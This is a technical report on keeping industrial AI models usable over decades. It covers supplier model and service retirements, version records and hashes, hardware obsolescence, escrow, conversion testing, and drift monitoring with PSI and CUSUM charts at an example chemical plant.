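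Suppliers have a financial reason to retire models. Anthropic explains in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to their number. OpenAI instead said in its April 2026 notice that retiring old models would improve reliability and make choosing a model simpler. A customer replied on OpenAI's forum that this was "simply not a good enough reason". Withdrawing a model seems unlikely to improve reliability for a plant that has tested its assistant with that model.

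### Fine-tuned models

A turbine vendor might fine-tune a general model on thousands of its own service reports. Suppliers often store the fine-tuned model as changes to the base model's weights, and these changes are useless without the base model. Even a supplier that stores a complete copy has to keep it running on its servers. OpenAI therefore shuts down fine-tuned versions on the same schedule as their base models.

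OpenAI has given customers more time with fine-tuned models in the past. According to the forum thread, it withdrew one 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo in September 2024 but let customers keep using fine-tuned versions of it until October 2026. Azure still sets separate retirement dates for base models and fine-tuned versions. Its customers can run fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 until October 2027, about nine months after OpenAI shuts down both base models on its own platform.

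OpenAI is also closing self-serve fine-tuning, the service that lets customers start training runs themselves. New customers lost access in May 2026. Customers who had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it in July, and the rest will be unable to start new runs from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will work until OpenAI retires their base models.

A vendor with a fine-tuned assistant will therefore be unable to use this service to fine-tune the replacement model, or to correct a behavioural fault with further fine-tuning. It could instead put instructions and examples into each request, or fine-tune a model elsewhere. Either way, it must redo work it may have expected to reuse, then test an assistant that could behave quite differently.

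### Access after retirement

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic could then bring a retired model back, which it hopes to do at some point. But Anthropic keeps the weights, and the promise gives plant operators no right to use them. To cover the 30-year life of a plant that opens in 2027, the company would have to survive until 2057.

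Anthropic has gone further for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but kept available to paying users of its chat app and to API customers who request access. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that Anthropic intends to grant these requests liberally, so a plant that used Opus 3 could probably continue. However, Anthropic chose this model partly because users were fond of its character, and it has not committed to doing the same for every other model.

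Paid dedicated capacity would be more useful to a plant. OpenAI says developers may "in some cases" be able to reserve computing capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date. AWS similarly allows for private arrangements between a customer and a model's developer. Neither company publishes a price or says how long the access can last, so an owner who depends on it would need to agree on both before installing the assistant.

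Price may not be the main obstacle. For older models on Bedrock, the last part of the notice period is "extended access", during which the developer can charge more. According to the blog Barking Iguana, extended access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet costs $6 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $30 per million output tokens. If the example plant's assistant read a million tokens a day and wrote 100,000, it would cost $9 a day. Most plants could afford several times that, but extended access ends on the model's retirement date.

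### AI services sold to factories

Suppliers also end entire AI services, including ones designed for factories. AWS launched several of these on 1 December 2020. Monitron combined vibration and temperature sensors with a cloud-based model, and Lookout for Equipment built a model from readings from a plant's existing sensors (AWS, 2020). Lookout for Vision found defects in pictures of products. Panorama ran vision models on a device at the site, using the plant's existing cameras.

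| Service | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Lookout for Vision | Ended 31 October 2025 |
| Panorama | Ended 31 May 2026 |
| Lookout for Equipment | Closed to new customers 7 October 2025; ended 7 October 2026 |
| Monitron | Closed to new customers 31 October 2024; still running for existing ones in August 2026 |

None of the three AWS services that ended lasted six years from its announcement. AWS typically gives 12 months' notice before ending a service, according to its *Services in Sunset*. That is longer than most models get, but replacing a service can mean replacing equipment on site. The dates come from AWS's *Services in Full Shutdown*, its notice about Panorama and its *Preserve access and explore alternatives for Amazon Lookout for Equipment*. Those for Monitron come from AWS's *Maintain access and consider alternatives for Amazon Monitron* (2024) and *What is Amazon Monitron?*.

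Customers of AWS's Monitron service bought sensors to attach to their machines. In November 2023, AWS (2023) announced a version certified for explosive atmospheres, which a chemical plant might need. Eleven months later, AWS closed Monitron to new customers. It sold devices to existing customers until July 2025 and promised to honour their five-year warranty, including service support, so the last buyers should have support until about mid-2030.

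Owners who run a model on site can still depend on its supplier, as they did with AWS Panorama. The device did its vision processing locally (AWS, 2021), but owners installed applications from the cloud. In its security documentation, AWS told them to apply software updates through the Panorama console, which they could no longer reach after 31 May 2026. One customer asked on AWS re:Post what the plan was for devices already sold (*All Content tagged with AWS Panorama*).

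AWS suggested that Lookout for Equipment customers move to its IoT SiteWise service and supplied scripts for migrating their models. AWS had added the necessary anomaly detection to SiteWise in July 2025. By that October, it had included parts of SiteWise in a list of products whose availability was changing (AWS, 2025). InfoQ (2025) attributes the changes to AWS consolidating its products and dropping those that few customers used. A supplier can therefore retire a service that works well for one plant if too few others use it.

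Microsoft has withdrawn industrial products too. Project Bonsai helped engineers train learned controllers, much as Yokogawa's software does. Microsoft says it was in public preview in 2020. OnMSFT's *Microsoft abruptly axes Metaverse project, triggers staff layoffs* (2023) reported in October that Microsoft had discontinued it. In March 2023, Microsoft also ended all the Azure services that supported Azure Percept, a kit for running AI on site. Directions on Microsoft (2022) reported that Microsoft had announced this "rather quietly" in its documentation about five months earlier.

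Azure Anomaly Detector looked for unusual patterns in series of measurements. Its retirement gave customers more time, and let them keep more, than the others described here. According to Microsoft's *Anomaly Detector API Documentation*, customers could not create new resources after 20 September 2023, but the service would not retire until 1 October 2026. Microsoft's *Anomaly Detector* describes how the company published the algorithms as an open Python package, which remains available and which a plant with a capable engineer can run on its own computer.

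### Downloadable models

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, as with Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and many Chinese models. Once a plant has a copy and the means to run it, the developer cannot switch it off. A vendor that fine-tunes such a model can also keep the fine-tuned version.

A plant gets this benefit only if it has its own copy of the model. On 30 September 2026 AWS gave legacy status to more than two dozen downloadable models on Bedrock, including versions of Llama, Gemma, DeepSeek and Qwen, and it will remove them in March 2027. A plant that uses one of them through Bedrock will have to move, as it would with a model whose weights are secret, but it can run the same model elsewhere. A vendor's local model can also stop working if it needs a licence or an online service, as with the Yokogawa controllers that require both.

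A downloaded model usually comes with no promise of repair. If it has a behavioural fault, its developer may publish a better version or lose interest, but the copy in the plant stays the same either way. The plant's owner has to learn about the fault, decide what to do, pay for any work, and keep hardware and software that can run the old file. With a hosted model, the supplier maintains the servers and may correct faults in later versions, but the owner has to accept everything else that changed between versions.

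A hosted adviser seems acceptable for the example plant as long as the operators can run the process without it. At some point in 30 years, the supplier will probably retire the adviser before a replacement is ready. The soft sensor should stay local because the laboratory measures impurity only twice a day. If a supplier withdrew the sensor, the operators could go up to 12 hours without a new impurity figure.

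## Recording a model version and keeping it runnable

Keeping the soft sensor local protects it from a supplier's retirement dates, but the computer it runs on will wear out long before the plant closes. To move the sensor to new equipment without changing its estimates, the owner needs a record of the model's weights and everything else that produces those estimates.

### What fixes a model's behaviour

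| What to record | Local soft sensor | Hosted adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model file | The exact version name, since the supplier keeps the file |
| Input preparation | Which instruments it reads, their units, scaling and filtering | The prompt (standing instructions that go with each question) and any plant documents sent with it |
| Output rules | Alarm thresholds and limits | Filters and the randomness setting |
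| Software | Runtime (the program that executes the model), drivers, firmware, and the compiler that converted the model for its chip, with its settings | The assistant's own version; the supplier controls the rest |
| Number format | For example, 32-bit or 8-bit | The supplier's choice |
| Chip | Ordinary processor or AI accelerator | The supplier's choice |

The simple soft sensor formula from earlier can show why these items matter. Suppose engineers scale the readings first, so that temperature and pressure cover similar ranges:

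*t* = (*T* − 150) / 10

*p* = (*P* − 8) / 0.5

*y* = 120 + 40*t* − 10*p*

Temperature *T* is in °C, pressure *P* in bar and the impurity estimate *y* in parts per million (ppm). At 165 °C and 8.5 bar, *t* is 1.5, *p* is 1 and the estimate is 170 ppm. An alarm sounds when the estimate exceeds 160 ppm. Each row below changes one thing and keeps the trained weights (120, 40 and −10) the same.

| Change | Estimate | Alarm |
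|---|---|---|
| None | 170 ppm | Yes |
| Average temperature in the scaling goes from 150 to 155 °C | 150 ppm | No |
| Alarm threshold goes from 160 to 175 ppm | 170 ppm | No |
| New pressure sensor reports kilopascals instead of bar | −16,660 ppm | No |
| Chip rounds the weights to an 8-bit format | 169.1 ppm | Yes |

Anyone looking at the screen would notice a negative impurity reading. The change in scaling is more dangerous, because 150 ppm looks ordinary and an engineer could easily cause the error by recalculating the average from recent data. The 8-bit format has only 255 evenly spaced values here, so 40 becomes 39.69 and 10 becomes 10.39. An error of 0.9 ppm seldom matters unless the estimate is close to the alarm threshold.

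The same model can also produce different outputs on different chips. OpenVINO is Intel's software for converting and running neural networks. In its release notes, Intel lists a fix in version 2022.3.1 for differences between the outputs of ordinary processors and Intel's Myriad AI chips, but doesn't give the size of the differences.

The TM NPU, the Siemens module that runs neural networks beside a PLC, stores most of these items on one removable memory card. According to Siemens' *SIMATIC S7-1500/ET 200MP Technology Module TM NPU* (2023), the card holds the converted network, configuration files and a script that prepares the camera images, runs the network and passes on the result. Settings for the network can be in a configuration file or in the script. Siemens advises owners to back up the card routinely. The backup may still not include the model, because the script can also load networks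 from a file server while the module is running. The firmware is not on the card, and Siemens warns that later firmware may change the functions available to the script.

### Hashes, signatures and bills of materials

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. The common SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into 64 characters, which change if even one weight changes. But the original weights file has the same hash in every row of the table above. The owner should therefore also hash the scaling values, thresholds, scripts and software packages, and put all the hashes in one list. The hash of that list identifies the whole version except the hardware, which needs its own entry.

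Hashes don't prove who made a file, since an attacker who replaces a model may be able to replace its published hash too. With a digital signature, the vendor signs the hash using a secret key, and the plant checks the signature with a matching public key. Signatures would be useful for a TM NPU that loads networks from a file server, because that connection is unencrypted, according to Siemens. A valid signature shows that the model came from the vendor and has not changed since it was signed, though the vendor could still have signed a faulty model.

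A software bill of materials records such details in a standard form, which also helps people trace a fault through several products. CISA and its co-authors apply the same minimum elements, such as each component's producer and version, to AI as to all other software. For possible additions, they point to *A Shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence*, by the G7's cybersecurity working group.

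Two widely used file formats already have fields for AI. CycloneDX has had a component type for machine-learning models since 2023, with fields for the architecture, training datasets, inputs, outputs and performance results. SPDX added profiles for AI and datasets in 2024, with fields that include data preprocessing, training settings and decision thresholds.

Most of these fields are optional, and many take free text. A vendor could write "inputs are normalised" under preprocessing, which would be true of the soft sensor both before and after the faulty scaling change. The vendor also usually writes the bill of materials when it releases the product, before anyone at the plant has set the alarm threshold. The supplier keeps the file for the hosted adviser's base model, so neither the vendor nor the owner can hash it, and they have to trust the version name.

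Reading the details from the equipment also has limits. According to Siemens' *Data sheet 6ES7556-1AA00-0AB0*, the TM NPU supports the first four sets of standard identification data for industrial devices. These cover its order number, serial number, hardware and firmware versions, location, installation date and a short description. None of the fields is for the neural network. A technician could put a version label in the description, but would have to remember to update it whenever the card changes.

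### One product, many versions

Bachinger and Kronberger (2021) point out in *Concept for a Technical Infrastructure for Management of Predictive Models* that models that run close to machines usually need tuning for each installation. If the soft sensor's vendor has 40 customers and tunes the model for each plant, it has 40 versions of one product. Suppose it then releases an improved general version, and each customer waits for a planned shutdown to install it. If shutdowns are spread evenly over four years, 30 plants will still have the old version after a year. An owner can therefore learn very little about the model in their plant from "Version 2" on an invoice.

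Version numbers help people judge how big a change is. *Efficient Self-Learning and Model Versioning for AI-native O-RAN Edge* (Bensalem, Gentzen and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-part scheme for mobile phone networks. The first number changes for substantial revisions, such as a new architecture, and the second for targeted fixes. The version store also records how much processing power, memory and disk space each release needs. That would help a plant choose a replacement computer, though the paper tests its method only in simulation.

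The vendor needs a registry to know which plant has which model. Bachinger and Kronberger propose one that stores each model with the data behind it and links both to the sites concerned. When a better general model appears, the system could automatically tune it to each linked site's data. It would then test each tuned model on both old and new data to check that it is at least as accurate as the model it replaces. Their paper describes a concept and reports no measurements. They also point out that ModelDB, an earlier system, stored the steps used to produce a model but not the model itself, its training data or the version of the machine-learning software.

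Commercial systems now cover part of this. Microsoft describes a setup in which models are trained and registered in Azure, sent to a Siemens model manager at the plant, and monitored centrally. The Siemens software can package a model to run offline on factory devices, according to Siemens' *AI Suite on Industrial Edge*.

A registry can still list the wrong model. If a PC fails and a technician restores it from a two-year-old backup, the PC runs the old model again while the registry lists the new one. The PC should recalculate the hashes at every start and send them to the registry. On a closed network, a technician can compare them with the registry by hand after each repair.

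### How a stored model stops running

The software and equipment around a model file change even when the file stays the same. Many developers store neural networks in the ONNX file format. Each ONNX file records which version of the operator set it uses. The operator set lists the permitted calculations and defines each one exactly. An old runtime may reject a file that uses a newer set. Converting an old file to a newer set also needs care, because definitions sometimes change. Version 13, for example, changed the default dimension of the data along which the operator Softmax turns scores into proportions that add up to one. A converter that changed only the version number could produce a file that runs but gives wrong answers.

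Runtimes also drop old chips. The TM NPU contains a Myriad X, one of Intel's Movidius chips, and Siemens tells owners to convert networks with a version of OpenVINO that matches the module. Intel has repeatedly dropped AI hardware from OpenVINO:

- The first Movidius Neural Compute Stick, a USB accelerator, works only with versions up to 2020.3, according to Intel.
- Version 2022.3 left out all Movidius products. Intel told users to stay on 2022.1 until 2022.3.1 restored support.
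- On its support forum, Intel confirmed that version 2023.0 ended support for all Movidius accelerators.
- A different accelerator, GNA, was due to lose support in version 2024.0, according to Intel's *New and Changed in 2023.1*.

In a support article about the TM NPU, Intel names 2022.3.1 as the last version that supports the module's chip, but the release notes show that 2022.3.2 also supports it. An owner preparing an archive should keep 2022.3.2, which has later security fixes, and check that Siemens lists it as compatible.

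None of this stops a module already in service, but the owner needs an old version of OpenVINO to convert a corrected network. That version in turn needs an old version of Python and a suitable operating system. OpenVINO's later release notes list the end of support for Python 3.7 and Ubuntu 18.04, and for tools that earlier users needed to compress models and check their accuracy.

The TM NPU still appears to be on sale. Siemens launched it at a Nuremberg trade fair in 2018 (RCR Wireless, 2018) and said three years later that purchases were still subject to conditions (Siemens, 2021). Electric Automation Network, a reseller, lists it on an undated page as an "active product" that needs a special sales release. According to Vulners, a database of security flaws, Siemens defines an "active product" as the most current offering in a product category. A data sheet from October 2025 gives the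 firmware version as 2.0, the same as in the July 2023 manual. A product can evidently stay in the catalogue for years after the chip maker's current software has stopped supporting its chip.

The Jetson Xavier family described earlier is the best example of a documented withdrawal. NVIDIA's compiler normally produces a file for one type of graphics chip and one version of NVIDIA's runtime, so owners who move from a Xavier to a newer Jetson need the original network to compile it again. An archive that contains only the compiled file is of little use once the last compatible module fails.

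### Spares, virtual machines and escrow

The simplest remedy is to buy spares before sales end. If a module leaves the market in year 10 and each unit lasts ten years on average, failing at random, the example plant should expect two failures in its remaining 20 years. Four spares give it about a 95% chance of having enough. This assumes that spares don't age on the shelf, but some electronic parts do. At the reseller's price of $1,774.68, four TM NPUs would cost about $7,100, which is very little for a chemical plant. The owner would also have to stock memory cards, because the module accepts only one type.

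The owner has to hear about the end of sales in time to act. For the IOT2050, a small industrial computer, Siemens' *Spare Parts Supply Details* (2025) lists spare parts as available for three years from the phase-out notice. Those three years could begin and end between two of the example plant's shutdowns.

A virtual machine is a software copy of a whole computer, including its operating system. It can preserve an old version of OpenVINO with the right version of Python, and engineers can start it on new hardware decades later. A container, which Bachinger and Kronberger recommend for delivering models, packages the model with its libraries but still relies on the host's operating system. Neither can replace a missing AI chip. The preserved software also keeps its security flaws, so it should stay off the network. Other bugs remain too. For example, Intel's known issues for OpenVINO 2022.3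 include a driver problem that makes applications fail after a month of operation. Intel suggests a newer driver, so a plant that preserved the old one would still have the problem.

Escrow protects the owner if the vendor disappears. The vendor deposits material with a third party, which releases it under agreed conditions, such as bankruptcy or the end of support. For a learned model, the deposit should include the weights, training data, training code, compiler settings and test inputs. The deposit is of little use if it is outdated or incomplete. The owner can check the deposit by having an independent engineer build the model from it alone.

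A vendor whose assistant uses a hosted base model has no weights to put in escrow, and training data from other customers' plants may be too confidential to deposit. The owner also needs someone who can use the deposited material. Escrow seems worthwhile for a soft sensor that a small vendor built from the owner's plant data, but close to useless for an assistant that uses a hosted model.

### Moving the soft sensor to a new chip

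To check that a restored or converted model still behaves as before, the owner needs a stored set of inputs and the approved version's outputs for them. The inputs should be raw instrument readings, so that the test also covers units and scaling. They should cover start-ups, unusually hot running, failed instruments and cases where the model's estimate is close to the alarm threshold.

Suppose that in year 12 the soft sensor's PC fails and its maker no longer has spares. The replacement has an AI chip that uses 8-bit weights and inputs. The owner has 2,000 stored readings, 60 of them from hot running between 171 and 173.5 °C. Before testing the replacement, engineers write down that every estimate must be within 2 ppm of the stored one for it to be accepted. They choose 2 ppm because repeated laboratory tests of the same sample can differ by 5 ppm. They will also review every alarm that appears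 or disappears.

| Test | Readings up to 170 °C (1,940) | Hotter readings (60) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First conversion | All within 2 ppm | About 5 to 15 ppm too low | Rejected |
| Second conversion | All within 2 ppm | All within 2 ppm | Accepted after alarm review |

The average difference in the first test was less than 1 ppm, so a rule based on averages would have accepted the faulty version. The compiler had set the chip's input range from a sample of readings the engineers supplied, none of which was above 170 °C. The chip therefore treated every hotter reading as 170 °C, and its estimates were too low in the conditions that produce the most impurity.

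For the second conversion, the engineers extend the range to 180 °C. The same 255 values now cover more temperatures, so the estimates are slightly coarser but still within the tolerance. Four alarms change, all in cases where the old estimate was within 2 ppm of the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 160 to 158 ppm restores any lost alarms but adds a few new ones. The engineers then add the new threshold to the version record, along with the new chip, compiler settings and hashes.

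The accepted version reproduces the old one, including its mistakes. If the process has changed since the owner stored the readings, the sensor could pass this test and still give wrong results for today's product.

Questions are also worth storing for the hosted adviser, but its answers can't be checked against a numerical tolerance because their wording can vary between runs. Experienced operators would have to judge whether each answer is still correct and safe.

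### Why rerunning is not retraining

An owner who has the soft sensor's weights, preparation steps, software and a suitable chip can get the same estimates for another 20 years. If the process changes, producing a corrected model also requires the readings and laboratory results used in training, because the weights don't contain them. The owner also needs the training code and settings, and a record of which data the engineers threw out and why. For example, if someone removed a month of readings because a thermometer was faulty and nobody wrote that down, the next engineer may put them back in.

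Even with all of this, retraining may not give the same weights. Neural-network training usually starts from random numbers and processes the examples in random order. Engineers can store the random seed, but different chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently, and these tiny differences can grow over thousands of training steps. The retrained model needs the full tests for a new model. The 2 ppm rule would be the wrong standard for it, since the owner presumably wants some of the estimates to change.

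Contracts often separate the ability to run a model from the ability to make a new one. A Yokogawa customer with a working licence and hardware can keep running its learned controller, but would need Yokogawa, or a new simulator and training system, to make another.

For a soft sensor, the owner may not need the vendor's original training data. If the owner keeps each of the roughly 2,900 laboratory results between two shutdowns with the instrument readings from the time of sampling, an engineer could probably train a simple replacement from scratch. Many plants compress or delete old measurements in the plant's data historian to save space, so the owner should export the readings while they are still detailed enough, together with the laboratory results and a note of every instrument replaced or recalibrated. This costs little and, unlike escrow, doesn't depend on the vendor's cooperation.

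## Monitoring a model for drift and misbehaviour

Engineers can check whether the soft sensor is still accurate by comparing its estimates with the laboratory results that the owner keeps for retraining. These results arrive only twice a day, so engineers also watch the sensor's inputs, which can give an earlier warning.

### Why an unchanged model gets worse

*Towards CRISP-ML(Q)* (Studer, Bui and colleagues, 2021), a guide to machine-learning projects written mainly at Mercedes-Benz and the Technical University of Berlin, gives three causes of drift: changes in the process, ageing equipment and instruments, and updates to the surrounding system, such as a change in a signal's unit.

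The soft sensor formula from the previous section, *y* = 120 + 40*t* − 10*p*, shows how much the results can differ. A rise of 10 °C adds 1 to *t*, which raises the estimate by 40 ppm.

| What happens | Recorded temperature | Estimate | True impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thermometer ages and reads 3 °C low | 3 °C lower | 12 ppm lower | Unchanged |
| A new feedstock needs 8 °C more heat | 8 °C higher | 32 ppm higher | Higher, but perhaps not by 32 ppm |
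| A new catalyst makes 15 ppm more impurity under the same conditions | Unchanged | Unchanged | 15 ppm higher |

The new catalyst is the only change that certainly altered the relation between the inputs and the right answer. The new feedstock may have altered it too, or may only have moved the plant to temperatures where the formula was never accurate.

The right remedy depends on the cause. If engineers retrain the sensor while the thermometer reads low, the new model will compensate for the error, and its estimates will be 12 ppm too high once somebody replaces the thermometer.

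### Checking the inputs

An input check compares recent readings with the training data and needs no laboratory. One common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which is widely used in credit scoring. An engineer divides the range of an input into bins, works out the share of readings in each, and calculates:

*PSI* = Σ (*a* − *e*) ln(*a* / *e*)

Here *e* is a bin's expected share, taken from the training data, *a* is its actual share in recent readings, and Σ means adding up over all bins. A bin contributes nothing if the two shares are equal and a positive amount if they differ in either direction. These are invented figures for one month at the example plant:

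| Temperature | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 150 °C | 25% | 15% | 0.051 |
| 150–160 °C | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| 160–170 °C | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Above 170 °C | 5% | 15% | 0.110 |
| **Total** | 100% | 100% | **0.224** |

By a common rule of thumb, a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a major change. The PSI here is just under 0.25, although the plant now spends three times as long above 170 °C, where the sensor had the least training data. An engineer should therefore check the individual bins as well as the total PSI, and set limits based on the plant's own history.

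Small samples also push the index up. When nothing has changed, it averages roughly the number of bins minus one, divided by the number of recent readings. An engineer who sorted a month's 60 laboratory results into ten bins would get about 0.15 by chance alone. Taking readings every minute may not solve this. A 30-day month would have 43,200 of them, but each is nearly a copy of the one before, so together they may cover only a few dozen distinct operating conditions.

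The population stability index (PSI) measures drift in one input at a time. It can miss a plant running at combinations of temperature and pressure that were absent from the training data, because each can still keep its usual spread. The index may also rise every summer, so it often helps to compare July with the previous July.

Simpler checks also help. Studer and colleagues recommend writing down the permitted range and format of every input and having the model reject readings that don't fit. A range check would have caught the pressure sensor that switched to kilopascals. CISA and its co-authors recommend logging a model's inputs and outputs with timestamps. They also suggest setting limits on the outputs with the statistical methods factories use for product quality, and showing the results on the operators' existing screens.

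None of these checks would reveal the new catalyst in the first table, because both the inputs and the estimates stay the same.

### Checking the errors

To detect a change like that, the plant has to compare estimates with later measurements. A single comparison means little because laboratory results vary. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up successive errors, so small errors in the same direction eventually produce a total large enough to detect.

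Suppose the difference between the laboratory result and the estimate normally averages zero, with a standard deviation of 6 ppm. Dividing each difference by 6 gives a standardised error *z*. After each sample, the plant updates this sum:

*C*(*t*) = max(0, *C*(*t* − 1) + *z*(*t*) − *k*)

The allowance *k* is subtracted at each step, so ordinary scatter seldom builds up. The sum never falls below zero, and it triggers an alarm when it exceeds a chosen level. This sum detects estimates that are too low, and a second sum, with the sign of *z* reversed, detects estimates that are too high. The two-sided form uses both.

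In the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) explains that *k* should be half the shift the engineer most wants to catch. With that choice, the chart detects the shift sooner on average than any other chart with the same false alarm rate. A common default is *k* = 0.5, for a shift of one standard deviation.

Here the sensor has just started to read about 6 ppm too low, and the alarm level is 5:

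| Sample | Laboratory minus estimate | *z* | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 ppm | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | +9 ppm | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | +6 ppm | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | −3 ppm | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | +12 ppm | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 | +9 ppm | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 7 | +3 ppm | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 8 | +15 ppm | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 9 | +6 ppm | 1.0 | 5.5 (alarm) |

The alarm comes after four and a half days. The classic control chart, which triggers an alarm only when a single value is more than three standard deviations from normal, would not have triggered one, because no difference reached 18 ppm. On average, it takes 44 samples, or 22 days, to detect this shift.

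### How long detection takes

The statistical software company SAS publishes tables of how many samples a CUSUM chart takes, on average, to signal. The table below converts some of the figures for two-sided charts into days, assuming two samples a day.

| *k* and alarm level | Time between false alarms | To catch 1.5 ppm (0.25 SD) | To catch 3 ppm (0.5 SD) | To catch 6 ppm (1 SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
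| 0.5 and 4 | 84 days | 37 days | 13 days | 4 days |
| 0.5 and 5 | 233 days | 70 days | 19 days | 5 days |
| 0.5 and 6 | 638 days | 125 days | 26 days | 6 days |
| 0.25 and 8 | 184 days | 42 days | 14 days | 6 days |
| 0.25 and 10 | 518 days | 62 days | 18 days | 7 days |

With the usual settings of 0.5 and 5, the chart gives a false alarm every 465 samples on average. It detects a shift of one standard deviation in about 10 samples and a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation in about 139. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter in an online textbook, gives the same false-alarm figure for these settings.

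A standard approximation by the statistician David Siegmund provides an independent check. For a one-sided chart with alarm level *h* and a shift of *δ* standard deviations, the average number of samples before an alarm is about:

*N* = (e^(−2*Δb*) + 2*Δb* − 1) / (2*Δ*²), where *Δ* = *δ* − *k* and *b* = *h* + 1.166

With no shift, this gives 938 samples before a false alarm, so two such charts running together would give one about every 469 samples. For a shift of one standard deviation, it gives 10.3 samples before an alarm. For a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, it gives 142, or 140 once the other chart's rare alarms are included. The published figures are sound as long as the errors are independent and normally distributed.

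The default settings of 0.5 and 5 may not be the best choice for a soft sensor. Settings of 0.25 and 10 more than double the time between false alarms and catch the two smaller shifts slightly sooner, but they take about two days longer to catch a shift of 6 ppm. They seem the better choice if the owner expects slow drift more than sudden faults.

All these times are averages. At the default settings, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 79%, and the plant can expect about six false alarms between one planned shutdown and the next.

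### When errors come in runs

Errors at a plant are rarely independent. A tank of unusual feedstock may push every estimate in the same direction for three days, and the six samples taken in that time then contain much less information than six unrelated ones. If the correlation between consecutive errors is 0.5, and it halves with each additional sample separating them, an average of many samples is only as precise as an average of a third as many independent ones.

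*Performance of Conventional X-bar Chart for Autocorrelated Data Using Smaller Sample Sizes* (Prajapati, 2013) reviews research on control charts for autocorrelated data. In one of the reviewed papers, more than 70% of the processes studied had correlated data. Others found that positive correlation makes CUSUM charts give more false alarms. It may also shorten the time needed to detect small and moderate shifts, and lengthen it for large ones. The faster detection is less useful than it seems, because a chart that signals often will also happen to signal soon after a real change.

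*SPC with correlated observations for the chemical and process industries* likewise reports more false alarms when observations are correlated. By a rough calculation, a correlation of 0.5 would give the example plant a false alarm every few weeks, rather than every 233 days as listed in the table. An engineer who relied on the table would conclude that the sensor was failing.

The usual remedy is to predict each error from the previous one and chart only the leftover error. This restores the false alarm rate but weakens the signal, because, as Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues (2019) explain in *Model Based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams*, the prediction soon adapts to the shift. With a correlation of 0.5, a lasting shift of 6 ppm appears in full in the first leftover error but as only 3 ppm in every later one. The leftover errors also have a smaller standard deviation,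 5.2 ppm instead of 6, which makes up for part of the loss. Siegmund's formula then gives about 28 samples, so the plant needs about two weeks to catch the shift, compared with five days in the table.

Larsen and colleagues propose a different test. For each possible starting date in a moving window, they estimate the size of shift that would best explain the errors since then, and they raise an alarm if the evidence for the best candidate is strong enough. In simulations, the method detected shifts about as well as a properly tuned CUSUM and was more likely to identify when the shift began. An engineer could check the maintenance log for that date and perhaps find a new thermometer or a change of supplier. The simulations assumed that the correlation was already known, but a plant has to estimate it. Prajapati cites work showing that errors in such estimates can seriously increase false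 alarms.

An owner can use an existing procedure. The ISO standard *Control charts* has a part on CUSUM charts that covers correlated data, outliers and estimating when a change began.

### What plants have learned so far

Plants have used data-driven models longest in soft sensors and in model predictive control, where a controller uses a model of the process to predict the effect of its next moves. Engineers at Shell and, separately, in France developed predictive control in the 1970s, and refineries were among its first users. To build the model, engineers usually move a valve and record how the process responds.

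Both kinds of model need regular upkeep because fouled heat exchangers, ageing catalysts and new product grades change the process. Operators may also switch off a controller they no longer trust. This is common engineering experience rather than a measured rate of decline, so it supports planning for maintenance, but the owner of the example plant cannot use it to predict whether the soft sensor will last six months or six years.

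The published results for the learned controller at ENEOS cover steam use, product quality and liquid level. They show that the column it controls ran well, but not how closely the simulator used to train the controller still matches the real column.

Recent studies of industrial models mostly explain why upkeep is difficult. For *The extra mile to take*, Abukwaik, Kloepper and colleagues (2021) from the automation company ABB interviewed 29 experts who develop models for chemical plants, refineries, paper mills and similar sites. They conclude that drift seriously affects production and the environment, and that many industrial sites do not yet do continuous monitoring well enough to let models adapt safely. They give no figures for how quickly models decline.

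*Challenges and Solutions for Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Manufacturing Maintenance* (Rajashekarappa, 2026), a thesis at Chalmers University in Sweden, lists poor upkeep of deployed models as one of four connected obstacles, alongside problems with infrastructure, scaling and skills. Maintenance teams often know their machines very well but lack the digital skills to look after a model.

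*Towards Industry 5.0*, a 2025 conference paper by Fathi, Sadurski and colleagues, covers models at an ABB plant in Switzerland. It gives the example of a machine that runs at 90% of capacity by day and 60% by night, with a separate version of the model for each. A drift check that compared the night's readings with the day's training data would raise a false alarm every evening.

An owner can measure decline directly by keeping the original model and running it on each later year's readings and laboratory results. Studer and colleagues similarly suggest comparing new versions with old ones to learn how quickly a model deteriorates. If the yearly results jump after a shutdown and otherwise change little, the owner has reason to check the sensor after each shutdown as well as on fixed dates.

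### Late and missing answers

The example plant gets a laboratory result every 12 hours, but staff may have to wait months to check a model that predicts pump failures. Abukwaik and colleagues note that staff can confirm a predicted failure only after taking the pump apart, moving it to a workshop and inspecting it. If they throw the pump away and replace it, nobody learns whether the prediction was right.

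Fathi and colleagues argue that a fall in accuracy is therefore a poor trigger for updating such a model, because the fall becomes visible only after a machine has stopped. They want operators to report problems directly to the engineer who maintains the model. That is sensible, but their design assumes that the operators' feedback is accurate, and operators would have trouble seeing the hidden errors described below.

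### Controllers that hide a model's error

Suppose the example plant starts using the soft sensor to control temperature automatically, with a target impurity of 140 ppm. The thermometer then starts reading 3 °C low. The estimated impurity drops to 128 ppm, so the controller adds heat until the estimate returns to 140 ppm. The thermometer now shows its old reading, but the true temperature is 3 °C higher and the true impurity is 152 ppm.

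Checks on the sensor's temperature input and its output find nothing, because every reading it uses and every estimate it produces looks normal. Laboratory tests would detect the error, and higher steam use might be a clue.

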